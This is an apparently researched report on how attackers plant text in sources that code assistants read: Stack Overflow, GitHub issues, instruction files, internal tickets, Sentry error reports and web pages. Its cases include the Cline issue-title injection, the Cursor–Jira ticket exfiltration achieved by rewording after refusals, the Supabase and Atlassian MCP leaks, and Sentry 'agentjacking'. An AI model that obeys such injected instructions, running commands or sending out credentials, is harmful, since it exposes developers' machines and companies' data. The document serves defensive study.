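An answer about card payments in Flask would interest many developers, but it would compete with older answers that have years of votes. An answer about a library released in 2026 would have little competition on the site, because few people now ask questions there. But fewer developers would need it, and their assistants might find the library's own documentation first. The Raydium attacker chose a subject between these extremes, with thousands of readers and no official Python library.

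The decline might make the site safer, since there are fewer new questions to plant text under and volunteers can more easily read them all. At 47 questions a day, a few dozen active reviewers could check every new question and its answers, which would have been impossible at the 2014 rate of nearly 6,700 a day.

It might also make planted text harder to notice. On a busy site, many people try an answer, and some vote it down or explain what went wrong. A developer whose assistant retrieves the answer may never open the page, and the official MCP server is for retrieving posts, so this use leaves no comment. Question counts don't measure how many people read or review answers, so they can't show how much of this scrutiny remains.

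The loss of readers probably matters more for old questions. An attacker can answer an old question, because most of the 24 million existing ones still accept answers. A late answer may get only one review, and after that it is left to passing readers to find its faults. New questions may be better protected than before, if enough reviewers have stayed.

### Copies of the archive

Deleting an answer from the site doesn't remove it from existing copies. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), an unofficial 91.6-gigabyte download, contains the network's data up to the end of 2025. A company that builds a knowledge base from this file will keep serving any planted answer it contains, even if moderators have since deleted it from the site. The company would have to compare its copy with the live site to discover the deletion.

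An honest answer can also become dangerous without anyone editing it, if a stranger registers the name of a deleted package it recommends. Reviewers have no reason to look at the answer again, because its text and votes have not changed.

### A site on which agents post

In June 2026, Stack Overflow opened Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate site for AI agents. Agents search it for solutions, post what they have learned, vote, and report whether other agents' advice worked. According to zsy-arch's documentation for *sofa-mcp*, an unofficial tool that connects to both sites, the new site doesn't contain the original site's archive. Text planted on one site therefore doesn't automatically appear on the other.

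Each agent belongs to a person with a Stack Overflow account, whose reputation is tied to what the agent posts. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that publication requires human review and approval. Stack Overflow's official announcement (2026) says only that the site's skill file instructs the agent to show its owner a draft before publishing, and an agent might not follow that instruction. More importantly, this step can catch an agent's mistakes but can't stop an attacker from planting text, because the person who approves the draft is the agent's own user.

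After a post is published, protection depends on other agents. The site combines votes and test reports into a trust score for each post and treats a score of 60 or more as trusted. According to the copy of the skill file in skills.sh's *sofa* (2026), agents should prefer higher-scoring posts but not treat a score as a guarantee, and should treat the steps in "Playbooks", the site's reusable procedures, as untrusted content.

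These scores should work well against advice that simply fails. But an agent that tried the insecure payment code would see a successful payment and might report that the solution worked, which would raise the post's score.

The site's reach was still small when skills.sh recorded 497 installations of the skill, first seen there on 22 May 2026. That reach could grow quickly if makers of code assistants connected their products to the site by default. Stack Overflow acknowledges that one bad post among its "Blueprints", which are reusable designs, could mislead every agent that builds the same kind of system.

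## Open-source repositories

Answers on Stack Overflow often link to code on GitHub. Besides code, a public repository holds a README, issues (bug reports and requests from users), comments and sometimes an instruction file, all of which an assistant can read. Each part has its own write path, so an attacker who can't change a payments library's code may still be able to leave a comment that an assistant reads while working on that library.

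### Who can write to each part

IMAP SDC, a space mission's data centre, lists in its *GitHub Access & Permissions Guide* for contributors what any GitHub user can do in a public repository without an invitation. They can open issues, comment, edit the titles and descriptions of their own issues, fork (copy) the repository and create pull requests. They can't merge anything, and the project's automated tests won't run on their code until a team member approves.

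People can also change what they have already posted. In an organisation's repositories, even users with the lowest role, "read", can edit and delete their own comments, according to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*. An attacker could post a harmless comment and rewrite it after the maintainers have looked at it.

| Part | Who can write to it | Check before an assistant can read it | How an assistant usually reads it |
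|---|---|---|---|
| Code and README | Maintainers, or anyone through an accepted pull request | A maintainer's review | In a clone or a code-search collection |
| Open pull request | Anyone with an account | Usually none | When a developer asks an agent to review it |
| Issues and comments | Anyone with an account | Usually none | When an agent works on the issue or sorts new ones |
| Instruction file | Whoever can commit, or anyone through an accepted pull request | The same review as code | Automatically, when an agent starts work in a clone |
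| A repository of one's own | Anyone with an account | None | In a clone, a code-search collection or web results |

Projects can tighten the review of particular files. Microsoft's *How does GitHub organization and permissions work?* describes the CODEOWNERS file, which names the people responsible for parts of a repository. When a pull request changes one of their files, GitHub automatically asks them to review it. A project can list its instruction file there as well as its code. The request doesn't block a merge unless the project also has a rule requiring the owner's approval.

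None of this applies to an attacker's own repository. According to GitHub, a repository owned by a personal account has only two permission levels, owner and collaborator, and the attacker is the owner.

### How an assistant comes to read them

A code-search collection normally copies the files in a repository's main version. To plant code in the collection, an attacker therefore has to get it past a maintainer, as in the upstream-contributor attack that Gadey and colleagues assumed, or put it in a repository that the attacker owns and the collection includes.

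A clone contains the committed files and their history, but not issues and comments. GitHub stores those separately, so an assistant has to fetch them through GitHub's website, its API or an MCP server. An assistant that is only asked to help with cloned code may never retrieve them.

An agent assigned to an issue has a harder problem, because the issue is its task. A developer who tells an agent to fix the bug in a certain issue wants it to act on a stranger's words. A report that recommends switching to another package could be sound advice or an attack, and the agent can't tell which from the report's place in the input.

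Some projects let an agent respond to every new issue without waiting for a developer. One was Cline, an open-source code assistant with several million installations.

### The Cline incident

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude read and replied to each new issue. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account of what went wrong, any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that hosted it. An outsider could therefore get a command to run through the text of an issue. IMAP SDC, by contrast, requires approval before the project's tests run an outsider's code.

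The job put the title of each issue straight into Claude's prompt. An attacker therefore had no ranking to overcome, and $r$, the probability that the planted text reaches the model, was 1. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) reports that he found the flaw in late December and tested it on his own copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in the title on every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. Opus 4.5 was much stronger than most of the models in the experiments on poisoned collections, so a capable model is not enough protection when it is set up to handle whatever strangers write.

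Claude could read Cline's code in this job but not change it. However, this job and the one that published Cline's nightly versions used the same cache, which stores files to speed up later jobs. Someone who took control of Claude's job could still tamper with the cached files and steal the keys Cline used to publish its software.

Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without getting an answer. He made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

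Someone else had already tried it 12 days before Khan's disclosure. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened the issue on 28 January. The issue's title copied an instruction from Khan's test repository, which had been public since early January. About five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error", which would have made it look like a mistake to a maintainer who glanced at the list afterwards.

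The attacker used someone else's idea and needed only a GitHub account to carry it out. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably looking for bugs to report, partly because the same account had probed a test repository at the software company New Relic the day before.

When Cline replaced its publishing keys on 9 February, it deleted the wrong npm token. The page that should have listed active tokens showed none, so the team believed it had finished. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working keys. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

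On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, someone used the forgotten token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only functional change was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that developers give broad access to their machines. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads before the maintainers published a clean version and marked this one as deprecated nearly eight hours later. As with other packages, the download count overstates the number of people affected.

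StepSecurity, the monitoring company where Likhith works, flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. Cline's earlier releases had come from its build service with proof of their origin, but this one came from a user account without any. Santos-Grueiro found that this warning sign was unavailable for most attacked npm packages. It worked here, but it alerted StepSecurity's customers and did not stop npm from serving the file. Trusted publishing hadn't prevented the release, because the old token still worked alongside it. Cline has since removed its long-lived npm tokens.

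Nobody disputes that the release did little damage. Rizwan and Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack Targeting Cline Installs OpenClaw*, both call the impact low. Likhith is more worried about OpenClaw as a foothold and cites a serious flaw in its older versions, but the script installed the newest version, which no longer had that flaw. Bargury makes a better objection to the low severity rating, which is that whoever held the token could have published malware, and the harm was small because they chose a harmless package.

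The issue title probably led to the release, but this has not been proven. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief took the token, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the triage job. The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, just after the issue appeared, and considers the triage job the most obvious way in.

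If that is what happened, the planted text was visible for about five minutes, while the token it exposed worked for another 20 days. Almost no developers' assistants could have retrieved the text, which was aimed at a single automated agent. The developers were harmed by installing an npm package they had good reason to trust. Anyone who judged the risk of a source by its number of readers would therefore have badly underestimated this one.

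The attack ended when people at Cline replaced the release and revoked the right token. Neither Claude nor the restricted permissions had stopped it. Cline has removed its AI triage jobs and says that any future automation will be read-only, without shell access.

### A clean repository

The Cline attacker wrote in somebody else's repository. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) examines what an attacker could do with only their own public repository. Hall and Engelbrecht work for 0DIN, a Mozilla team that pays people to report flaws in AI systems.

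One attack used what looked like an ordinary Python project, with setup notes and a setup script. The script fetched the harmful command from outside the project while it ran, so the command wasn't in any of the project's files. A developer gave Claude Code a link to the project and asked it to get the project running.

Claude Code installed the requirements, hit an error, and followed the project's documented fix, which started the script. The researchers gained control of the machine with the developer's permissions, including access to any passwords and keys stored there. Nothing stopped the attack, and the developer saw two routine status messages.

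The repository contained no instruction aimed at an AI system, so this is hardly a prompt injection in the usual sense. The setup notes explained how to set up the project, and Claude Code did so, as the developer had asked. A human who followed the same notes without reading the script would have had the same result. Using the agent removed the chance that a person would hesitate before running an unfamiliar script.

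Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they say that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack. A reviewer couldn't have read the harmful command, but could have seen that the script fetched text from elsewhere and ran it, which is a good reason to stop. The researchers themselves identify one line of the script as "the whole trick". A scanner that looks for known malware would probably miss the attack, but one that looks for scripts that run downloaded text might catch it.

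The report describes only one demonstration and doesn't give a success rate, the model name or the permission settings. According to the report, nobody had to approve a suspicious command, but the developer may have approved ordinary-looking ones. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work on a developer who runs Claude Code with confirmation prompts switched on.

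eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites a broader study that tried 314 prompt injections on coding editors. The injections got GitHub Copilot and Cursor to run malicious commands up to 84% of the time. Typical rates were lower, and the injections were explicit instructions, unlike the setup notes in the Mozilla project.

Keeping the command outside the repository conceals it and also lets the attacker change it at any time without a new commit. A developer who compares today's files with last month's will find no difference, and a team that inspected the project once and put it on an approved list would be approving whatever the attacker chose to send later. But the attack depends on the outside source staying up, so shutting that source down makes every copy of the repository harmless.

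The attacker still has to get developers to open the project. Hall and Engelbrecht suggest a link in a job advertisement, a tutorial or a chat message, which would reach only the people who come across it. The repository also needs to look popular if strangers comparing several projects are to choose it.

### Popularity as a filter

Developers often judge a repository by its stars. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 and found that 6.0 million of about 326 million stars had probably been bought or traded. An earlier version, also from 2024, was titled *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*.

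The team looked for two patterns. About 1.06 million stars came from accounts that starred one repository, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and were never active again. The other 4.93 million came from accounts that acted together. A group of accounts $A$ and a group of repositories $B$ fit this pattern if

$$|A| \ge 50, \quad |B| \ge 10, \quad \forall b \in B\ \exists t_b:\ \left|\{a \in A : a \text{ starred } b \text{ within } [t_b,\ t_b + 30 \text{ days}]\}\right| \ge 25$$

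At least 50 accounts and 10 repositories must be involved, and each repository must have received stars from at least 25 of those accounts within a 30-day period. Sellers find this pattern hard to avoid because they reuse accounts and promise customers quick delivery.

Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so a few fake stars don't prove that a project bought any. He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as having a fake-star campaign only if it gained more than 50 fake stars in one month and these made up more than half of that month's stars. Fake stars also had to exceed 10% of the repository's total. These criteria left 18,617 repositories. In July 2024, the worst month, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars was among them.

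The stars are called "suspected" fakes because nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake. The team therefore checked its method indirectly. The method detected 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign, and 90% of all the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. It misses small purchases, because its threshold is 50 stars and one seller accepted orders for 20.

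In July 2024, He and colleagues found sellers through an ordinary web search, advertising stars for $0.10 to $2.00 each. One malware repository in the study had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. Buying 109 stars at those prices would have cost about $11 to $218. A company that required repositories in its knowledge base to have at least 100 stars would have admitted this one.

The same repository had an issue, apparently from a victim, warning that it contained malware. An assistant that only cloned the project would not have received the warning. Issues are the part of a repository that strangers can write to most freely, and strangers can also use them to warn each other.

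Buying stars doesn't reliably bring an audience. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared on GitHub Trending, the site's list of fast-rising projects, although the archive the team used covers just five programming languages, so this understates the number. He and colleagues also estimated that a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer after that. A 1% increase in genuine stars was associated with 0.36% more the next month. These are correlations, and a badly run project might both buy stars and fail to attract users.

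Few of the repositories led to a package that people use. The team linked 229 of them to 738 packages on registries such as PyPI and npm, and 70% of those packages had no other package in their registry depending on them. Socket, which took part in the study, added an alert for such dependencies to its product. The alert fired for 283 of about two million customer lists of software components.

Bought stars don't work as advertising, but they can still get a repository past a filter that checks only whether its star count is high enough. He and colleagues didn't study how code assistants choose between repositories. Most of the campaigns seem to have targeted people looking for pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots.

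Issues, pull requests and comments are better evidence of real use than stars. The repositories with fake stars had few of them, and He and colleagues consider them much harder to fake. However, about 15% of the accounts behind the campaigns looked more realistic and had code of their own, and the researchers couldn't tell whether some of these belonged to real people. Evidence of real use also offers no protection when an attacker takes over an established project, because the project keeps its history of genuine activity.

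### Instruction files that travel with a project

An assistant retrieves planted code only if it matches the developer's question, but an agent reads an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md whatever the task, so $r$ is always close to 1. Attackers who can't guess the question would have to plant thousands of code examples, but they need to add only one line to an instruction file.

Once that line is in the project's main version, everyone who clones the repository or pulls an update gets it. It affects people who work on the project rather than those who only install it as a package, because agents usually take their guidance from the project they are working in. A popular payments library might have a few dozen such contributors, but they write the code that everyone else installs, so a few changes in how their assistants behave could affect many users.

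A stranger can propose the line in a pull request. A developer can also commit it unknowingly along with other changes, after an agent copies it from a poisoned Context Hub guide or a dependency writes its own AGENTS.md file. Reviewers have a fair chance of catching a strange sentence in a short file, but much less chance when the attacker uses invisible characters, as in the TrapDoor campaign, or when the sentence is a plausible preference for one package over another.

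A pull request can also be risky before anyone accepts it. A maintainer who downloads a stranger's version to try it out also gets the stranger's instruction file. If the maintainer then asks an agent in that folder whether the change is safe, the agent may first read instructions written by the person whose work it is checking. Maintainers can avoid this by first reviewing the change on GitHub's website, without an agent.

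Removing the line takes longer than adding it. The maintainers can delete it from the main version in a minute, but it stays in each developer's copy until that developer pulls the update, and in unfinished branches until someone merges the correction. People who start a new project by copying an old one also copy the file, often without reading it.

Nobody has yet measured how far such a line would spread, since neither NVIDIA's demonstration nor Shmueli's test followed a file from one developer's machine to another's. But sharing files between developers is a normal use of Git, and the second developer's agent probably wouldn't routinely ignore the text once it arrived.

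### Forks, mirrors and snapshots

In 84% of the repositories in the fake-star campaigns, fewer than ten days passed between the first and last recorded activity, and most of these repositories disappeared. An attacker's own repository is often short-lived compared with the malicious Python package that stayed on PyPI for more than three years, at least when the repository attracts attention.

Deleting a repository doesn't necessarily delete its forks, which belong to other accounts. On 12 May 2026, the source code of a criminal attack toolkit appeared on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs found that GitHub had apparently removed it soon afterwards, but users had already forked it several times. Those forks contained attack software that people wanted. A fork of an ordinary project with one planted function would be less conspicuous, and its owner might not know that anything was wrong.

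Forks also preserve text that a project has corrected. If a maintainer merges a flawed payment example and removes it a month later, every fork made during that month keeps the example until its owner updates it, and many owners never do. A developer is unlikely to come across an abandoned fork, but a code-search collection that includes forks could return the old example beside the corrected one. The example also stays in the original repository's history. Assistants normally read only the current files, but an agent can search the history too.

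Mirrors of a repository follow the original more closely, though whether they drop deleted text depends on how they are set up. A mirror that repeatedly copies the original will pick up a correction, but it may keep its last copy when the original disappears, much as Google's Go proxy kept the malicious modules that Bae and Yagemann studied.

Dataset snapshots often miss short-lived malicious code, though they can preserve the text of deleted issues. GH Archive still held the title of the deleted Cline issue, which had been up for five minutes, so Bargury could read it three weeks later. But GH Archive stores no repository files. World of Code, a research collection that does, had only a small part of the deleted repositories that He and colleagues studied, so they could examine most of them only through their names.

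Few assistants search GH Archive directly, but someone might build a knowledge base from an old snapshot so an agent can look up how other projects fixed similar bugs. Like a collection built from the Stack Exchange data dump, the knowledge base could still contain text that people have since deleted from the original site.

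## Internal wikis, tickets and chat

Public repositories contain little about how a particular company runs its systems. Companies keep this information in a wiki, tickets (records of bugs, tasks and customer requests), chat messages and sometimes a private question-and-answer site. The company behind the Flask shop might have a wiki page that names its approved payments library and a ticket about a checkout page that fails on phones. A code assistant needs both to work on the checkout page well, but someone outside the company may have written the ticket.

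### Whose permissions apply

An assistant reaches these systems through connectors, which are programs that search a system and return the text they find. Many connectors are MCP servers. When a developer asks for a fix to a checkout bug, the assistant calls the ticket tracker's connector and receives the ticket with its comments. If the connector also allows writing, the assistant can then comment on the ticket or close it.

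Some connectors, such as the one for Stack Internal, the company version of Stack Overflow, give the assistant the same access as the developer who signed in. According to Stack Overflow's *MCP Server Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, its MCP server obtains a short-lived token tied to the developer's account, and the developer's permissions determine what the assistant can read and write.

Other connectors use an account with wider access. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a case in which Cursor was connected to a company's database on Supabase, a database hosting service. The connection used an account exempt from row-level security, the rules that limit each user to certain records.

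Neither arrangement accounts for who wrote the text. Support staff have to read strangers' complaints, so their assistants can read them too. If a complaint contains an injected instruction and the assistant follows it, the assistant acts with the employee's permissions. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes the employee as the attacker's proxy, because the attacker never needs access to the connector.

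### The people and programs that write

| Writer | What they can usually write to | Name that readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Most wiki pages, tickets and chat channels | Their own |
| Contractor or partner | The projects somebody has shared with them | Their own |
| Thief with an employee's account | Whatever that employee can edit | The employee's |
| Member of the public | Support tickets, through a form or an email address | Whatever name they give |
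| Agent | Whatever its user can edit, if the connector allows writing | Often the user's |

An employee with a grudge could change which payments library the wiki lists as approved, but the edit would carry that employee's name. Someone using a stolen account, or a former contractor whose account still works, can make the same edit with less to fear. Members of the public normally can't edit the wiki, but they can submit text through the support form, which a company can't close without refusing its customers' requests.

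Chat contains text from all these writers. Many companies have other systems post alerts and ticket updates in chat, so a stranger's words can appear there under a familiar program's name. The message can remain there after someone deletes the original ticket.

### Support requests that reach an assistant

According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (Marina Simakov, 1 August 2025), many companies automatically copy customer support tickets into the system where they assign work to developers, such as the ticket tracker Jira. Anyone who emails such a company's support address can therefore place text in that system.

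Simakov connected Cursor to Jira and asked it for help with a ticket. The first ticket contained a request for secret keys, and Cursor declined. When Simakov reworded the ticket without naming the target, Cursor found a login token in the repository and sent it out. In a second test, Simakov targeted dummy cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the machine. Cursor refused several versions of the ticket before one worked. Its protection for files outside the project was switched on but did not stop it from reading them. Simakov had turned off automatic approval as a precaution, so the credentials never left the machine.

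These tests show that a ticket can lead to theft, but they give no success rate. They also start with the ticket already in Jira. A real attacker wouldn't see which versions had failed, but could easily send another email. Each failed ticket would remain in the tracker, where a person might read it.

Zenity reported the problem on 27 June 2025. Cursor's team replied three days later that it was a known issue, but did not announce a fix. They advised users to exclude sensitive files from the assistant's view and to connect only to servers with trusted content. Developers can't easily limit themselves to trusted content when the tracker that holds their work also holds customers' emails.

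Jira Service Management gives a company's customers a web portal where they can submit tickets, so their text enters Jira without being copied from another system. In a demonstration by Waizel and colleagues, an outsider submitted a ticket containing an injected instruction. A support engineer then used Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's MCP server, to process it. The model collected internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. An ordinary web search returned many companies' portals where attackers could try the same attack.

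The victim in this case was a support engineer, but a developer's code assistant can use the same server. Waizel and colleagues work for Cato Networks, which sells a product for controlling such tools, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious. But Atlassian, in a note to customers, also names prompt injection among the dangers of connecting AI tools to its products. It suggests giving the AI as little access as possible, asking a person to approve every change, and logging what the AI does. The note doesn't describe any change to the server. Approval would have helped in the demonstration only if the engineer had noticed what the model was about to write.

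The Supabase demonstration, by the security company General Analysis, also started with a customer's support message. A developer asked Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The message contained instructions for the assistant to fetch private records from the database and write them into a field the customer could see.

Willison writes that the account Cursor used bypasses row-level security, while Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that MCP bypasses it. Both can be right, because row-level security still applied to ordinary users but not to the account Cursor used.

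Supabase lets users make the assistant's access read-only, limit it to one project, and switch off groups of tools. It also wraps query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and it has experimented with models that look for dangerous content. Supabase found that these guardrails reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to a database that holds real customers' data. As of September 2025, Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

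Willison calls the combination behind such thefts the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Read-only mode would have blocked the route General Analysis used, which wrote the stolen records to the database as a new entry. It would not have been enough in Simakov's tests, where Cursor could also send data out by requesting a web address.

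### Error reports from the public

The most recent demonstration used Sentry, a system that collects reports of crashes and other errors from websites and apps. A website's code contains a key for sending these reports, and any visitor can read the key and use it to send reports. Sentry made the key public by design because visitors' browsers have to send the reports.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that researchers at Tenet Security sent fake errors containing a command, laid out to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent ran the command with the developer's permissions. The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, succeeding 85% of the time in controlled tests, even when the researchers had told the agents to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 exposed organisations, though agents at some of them might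 not have run the command.

Tenet's attack worked far better than Simakov's, which met repeated refusals. This may be because Simakov's tickets contained instructions for Cursor to look for secrets, whereas Tenet's reports recommended a diagnostic tool, which is normal in an error report.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. Sentry accepted that it was real but made no fundamental change, because it considered the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry did start filtering out one specific string, but an attacker could presumably avoid the filter by changing the text.

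On the day Tenet contacted Sentry, the software company Nutrient noticed alerts of this kind in its own error-monitoring channel. According to Nutrient's *Your logging system may be an agentic threat vector*, the alerts recommended a package with a name very similar to that of Sentry's real package, and carried tags that appeared to give an agent permission to run it. An engineer who didn't recognise the error asked his coding agent to investigate. The agent identified the package as a suspicious imitation and told him not to run it. Nutrient's security team later found that the package would have sent out all the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys.

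Nutrient treated this as a criminal attack, but it may have been part of Tenet's research. The package labelled its traffic as responsible disclosure and named Tenet, which Nutrient took for a disguise. HEAL Security reports that Tenet's tests used a similar label, and that Tenet counted more than 100 confirmed cases of real agents running its code. It also says the tests sent back only limited information about what was exposed. That doesn't fit well with what Nutrient found in the package, so the package's origin remains uncertain.

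Either way, the text reached a working engineer's agent inside a company that had not arranged a test, and the agent refused. The 85% from the controlled tests therefore may not apply to every company, although more than 100 successes outside the laboratory would be a serious result. Both figures come from Tenet.

### Agents that write to the sources they read

A connector with write access lets an agent add what it has read to a company's knowledge base. Stack Overflow's setup instructions for the Stack Internal MCP server list tools for searching the site and reading questions, articles and comments. Other tools let an agent publish articles, post questions and answers, edit existing ones, and vote. Agents can't post comments, because commenting still requires the website.

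Suppose a customer's ticket recommends an attacker's package to fix the checkout bug. One developer's agent follows the advice, sees the bug disappear and publishes an article about the fix. Months later, a colleague's agent searches Stack Internal for the same problem and finds the article. The fix now appears to come from inside the company, because the article was published through the first developer's account and may not mention the customer. An agent that tries the advice successfully could also vote for it. The article would remain even if someone deleted the original ticket.

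How easily this could happen depends on how much a person checks before publication, and Stack Overflow's documents differ on that. The FAQ describes a first release in which developers approve and publish their agents' drafts, with editing and voting planned for later. The setup instructions already list tools for editing and voting, so the FAQ is probably older. One listed tool only drafts a question for review and tags it as AI-generated. The instructions mention no such tag for articles or answers that an agent publishes directly, so readers may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent wrote them.

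Administrators had few ways to limit this when Stack Overflow wrote the FAQ. They could switch the server on or off for the whole organisation, but not for one agent or user. Stack Overflow links each contribution to the account or agent that submitted it and logs which tools the agents use, but it was still planning more detailed auditing of content. Someone investigating the false article could find out whose agent had published it, but might have to ask that developer which ticket the agent had been reading.

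Tenet's researchers described a quicker version of the same problem. SC Media reports that Sentry has its own agent, Seer, which analyses errors. When Cursor queries Sentry about a planted error, Seer reads it and returns the attacker's solution as its own finding. Cursor acts on the finding and runs the malicious package. A developer who told Cursor to treat raw error reports as untrusted but to rely on Sentry's analysis would still be at risk.

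### A rule that fits almost every request

A wiki also contains policies, such as which libraries developers may use or how new services should handle passwords. A false policy could affect many requests, provided the retriever selects it for all of them. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated military system in which a small language model, Llama 3.2, directs drones and ground vehicles guarding a set of gates. The system retrieves written rules much as a code assistant would.

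The knowledge base held 60 genuine rules. The retriever converts each text $x$ into a list of 768 numbers, $\phi(x)$, that represents its meaning. It measures how well a rule $r$ fits a command $q$ by the product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(r)$, and the three best rules go to the model. An attacker who knew the command could write a rule close to that one $\phi(q)$. Solanki and colleagues aimed instead at the average of the commands that operators were likely to give:

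$$\bar{\mathbf{e}}_Q = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \phi(q)$$

A rule near this average fits most of the commands fairly well, though none perfectly. One planted rule, which sent every unit to the north gate, reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands ($r = 0.85$). For an order to secure all the gates, it scored 0.844, while the best genuine rule, which required at least one unit at every gate, scored 0.832. With five planted rules, planted text filled an average of 2.65 of the model's three places, and adding more rules made little difference.

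The attack assumed a great deal of access. The attacker could add rules to the knowledge base, but could not change existing ones or see the operators' commands. The attacker also knew which model produced the numbers and how the owners had sorted the rules into categories. Solanki and colleagues suggest that an untrusted operator or a compromised upstream source could have this access. In a company, an employee who can edit the policy pages already has most of it. A customer with a support form does not, unless the company puts tickets and policies into the same searchable collection.

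The attacker has to know roughly what operators ask about, or there would be no average to aim at. Solanki and colleagues' claim that the attack requires no knowledge of the commands is therefore true only of the commands' exact wording. All 20 test commands concerned the same few gates and vehicles, which probably explains why one rule was enough here, while the blind attacker in Lin and colleagues' experiment needed thousands of examples. The closest equivalent in a company would be one team's short set of coding rules. A wiki with thousands of pages on unrelated subjects would be harder to cover with a single page.

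The experiment also left out $g$, because it counted a mission as a failure whenever a planted rule reached the model, regardless of what the model decided. Its measurements therefore don't establish the paper's claim that a single rule can corrupt mission decisions.

The paper's proposed defence looks for rules that are about equally close to all three categories of genuine rule, because a rule written to match every category doesn't clearly belong to any one of them. Together with a second detector, it caught all 24 planted rules and blocked no genuine ones. But the team set the threshold after seeing the gap between the genuine and planted rules, so a perfect score on those same rules is weak evidence. A planted rule written for just one category might escape this check, and the team has not yet tested that.

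*Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (2026) also starts with the attacker's documents already in the collection, but its attacker targets one known question. It assumes that the user and the application have already decided which sources may supply rules, and that the attacker can't change that decision. A company could similarly treat one protected set of pages as policy and everything in tickets and chat as information only. The assistant might still confuse the two, but employees would know which pages to guard.

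### Long life, more trust and one organisation

Internal text can last for years because nobody has a reason to remove it. Teams keep closed tickets as a record of how they solved a problem, and wiki pages often stay up after the people who wrote them have left the job. Outside researchers, who find much of the malware on PyPI, never see these pages. None of the demonstrations measured how long planted text lasts, so its lifetime can't be compared with the hours or years that malicious packages stay online.

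Developers also have good reason to prefer this text. Stack Overflow promotes Stack Internal as verified knowledge that agents should search before more general sources. For a question about the company's own payment system, there are no competing public pages and there may be only one internal page, so text planted on that page would have an $r$ close to 1.

Text planted in a company's internal sources can reach only the people who work there, but an attacker can plant the same text at many companies. For example, someone who has written one convincing error report can send it to every organisation whose Sentry key they can find. Attacking a single company may also be enough to affect many people if its product has many users, as the Cline incident showed.

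However, a company knows most of its writers by name. It can ask an employee why a page changed, suspend a stolen account, and revoke a former contractor's access. An edit history shows when a sentence appeared and lets anyone with permission restore the earlier version. The company can also delete text without persuading a registry or another site's moderators, and if it runs its own search index, it can rebuild the index the same day.

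These safeguards work best on the wiki, where a false policy would do the most damage. They help much less with tickets and error reports, where a customer's name may be invented and text that was hostile from the start has no earlier version to restore. Deleting a ticket also can't recover a secret that an assistant has already sent out.

If a company trusts its ticket tracker as much as its wiki because both require a company login to read, it is trusting some text that anyone could have written. The company could ask an employee to rewrite each customer's bug report before it enters the developers' tracker, but that takes time and doesn't suit error reports, which arrive automatically and often in large numbers.

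## Live web search and fetched pages

A code assistant can search the web when a company's own records don't contain the answer to a question. Anyone can publish a web page without approval from a maintainer, reviewer or registry. An attacker's main obstacle is getting the search service to list the page and rank it high enough for the assistant to open it.

### From a query to the model's input

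Suppose the Flask shop's checkout starts failing with an unfamiliar error message, and the developer asks Claude Code to fix it. The assistant writes a search query based on the request, the project and the error message. An outsider has little influence over the query unless the assistant has already read something the outsider planted.

The query goes to Anthropic's own search service. According to Anthropic, one call to the search tool can send up to eight queries as it refines the wording, so a planted page may get several chances to appear. The service alone decides the order of the results. The attacker controls the page's text, title and domain name, and can try to get other sites to link to it.

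Claude receives only the titles and addresses of search results, so a convincing title and domain name make it more likely to open an attacker's page. The fetching tool converts the page to Markdown (a simple text format) and reads up to 100,000 characters at a time. A separate model then usually extracts the answer, a step that Anthropic calls lossy by design because it may omit anything outside the assistant's request. This step may drop an injected instruction unrelated to the request, unless the instruction also misleads the extracting model. A flawed code example is more likely to get through because the assistant requested code.

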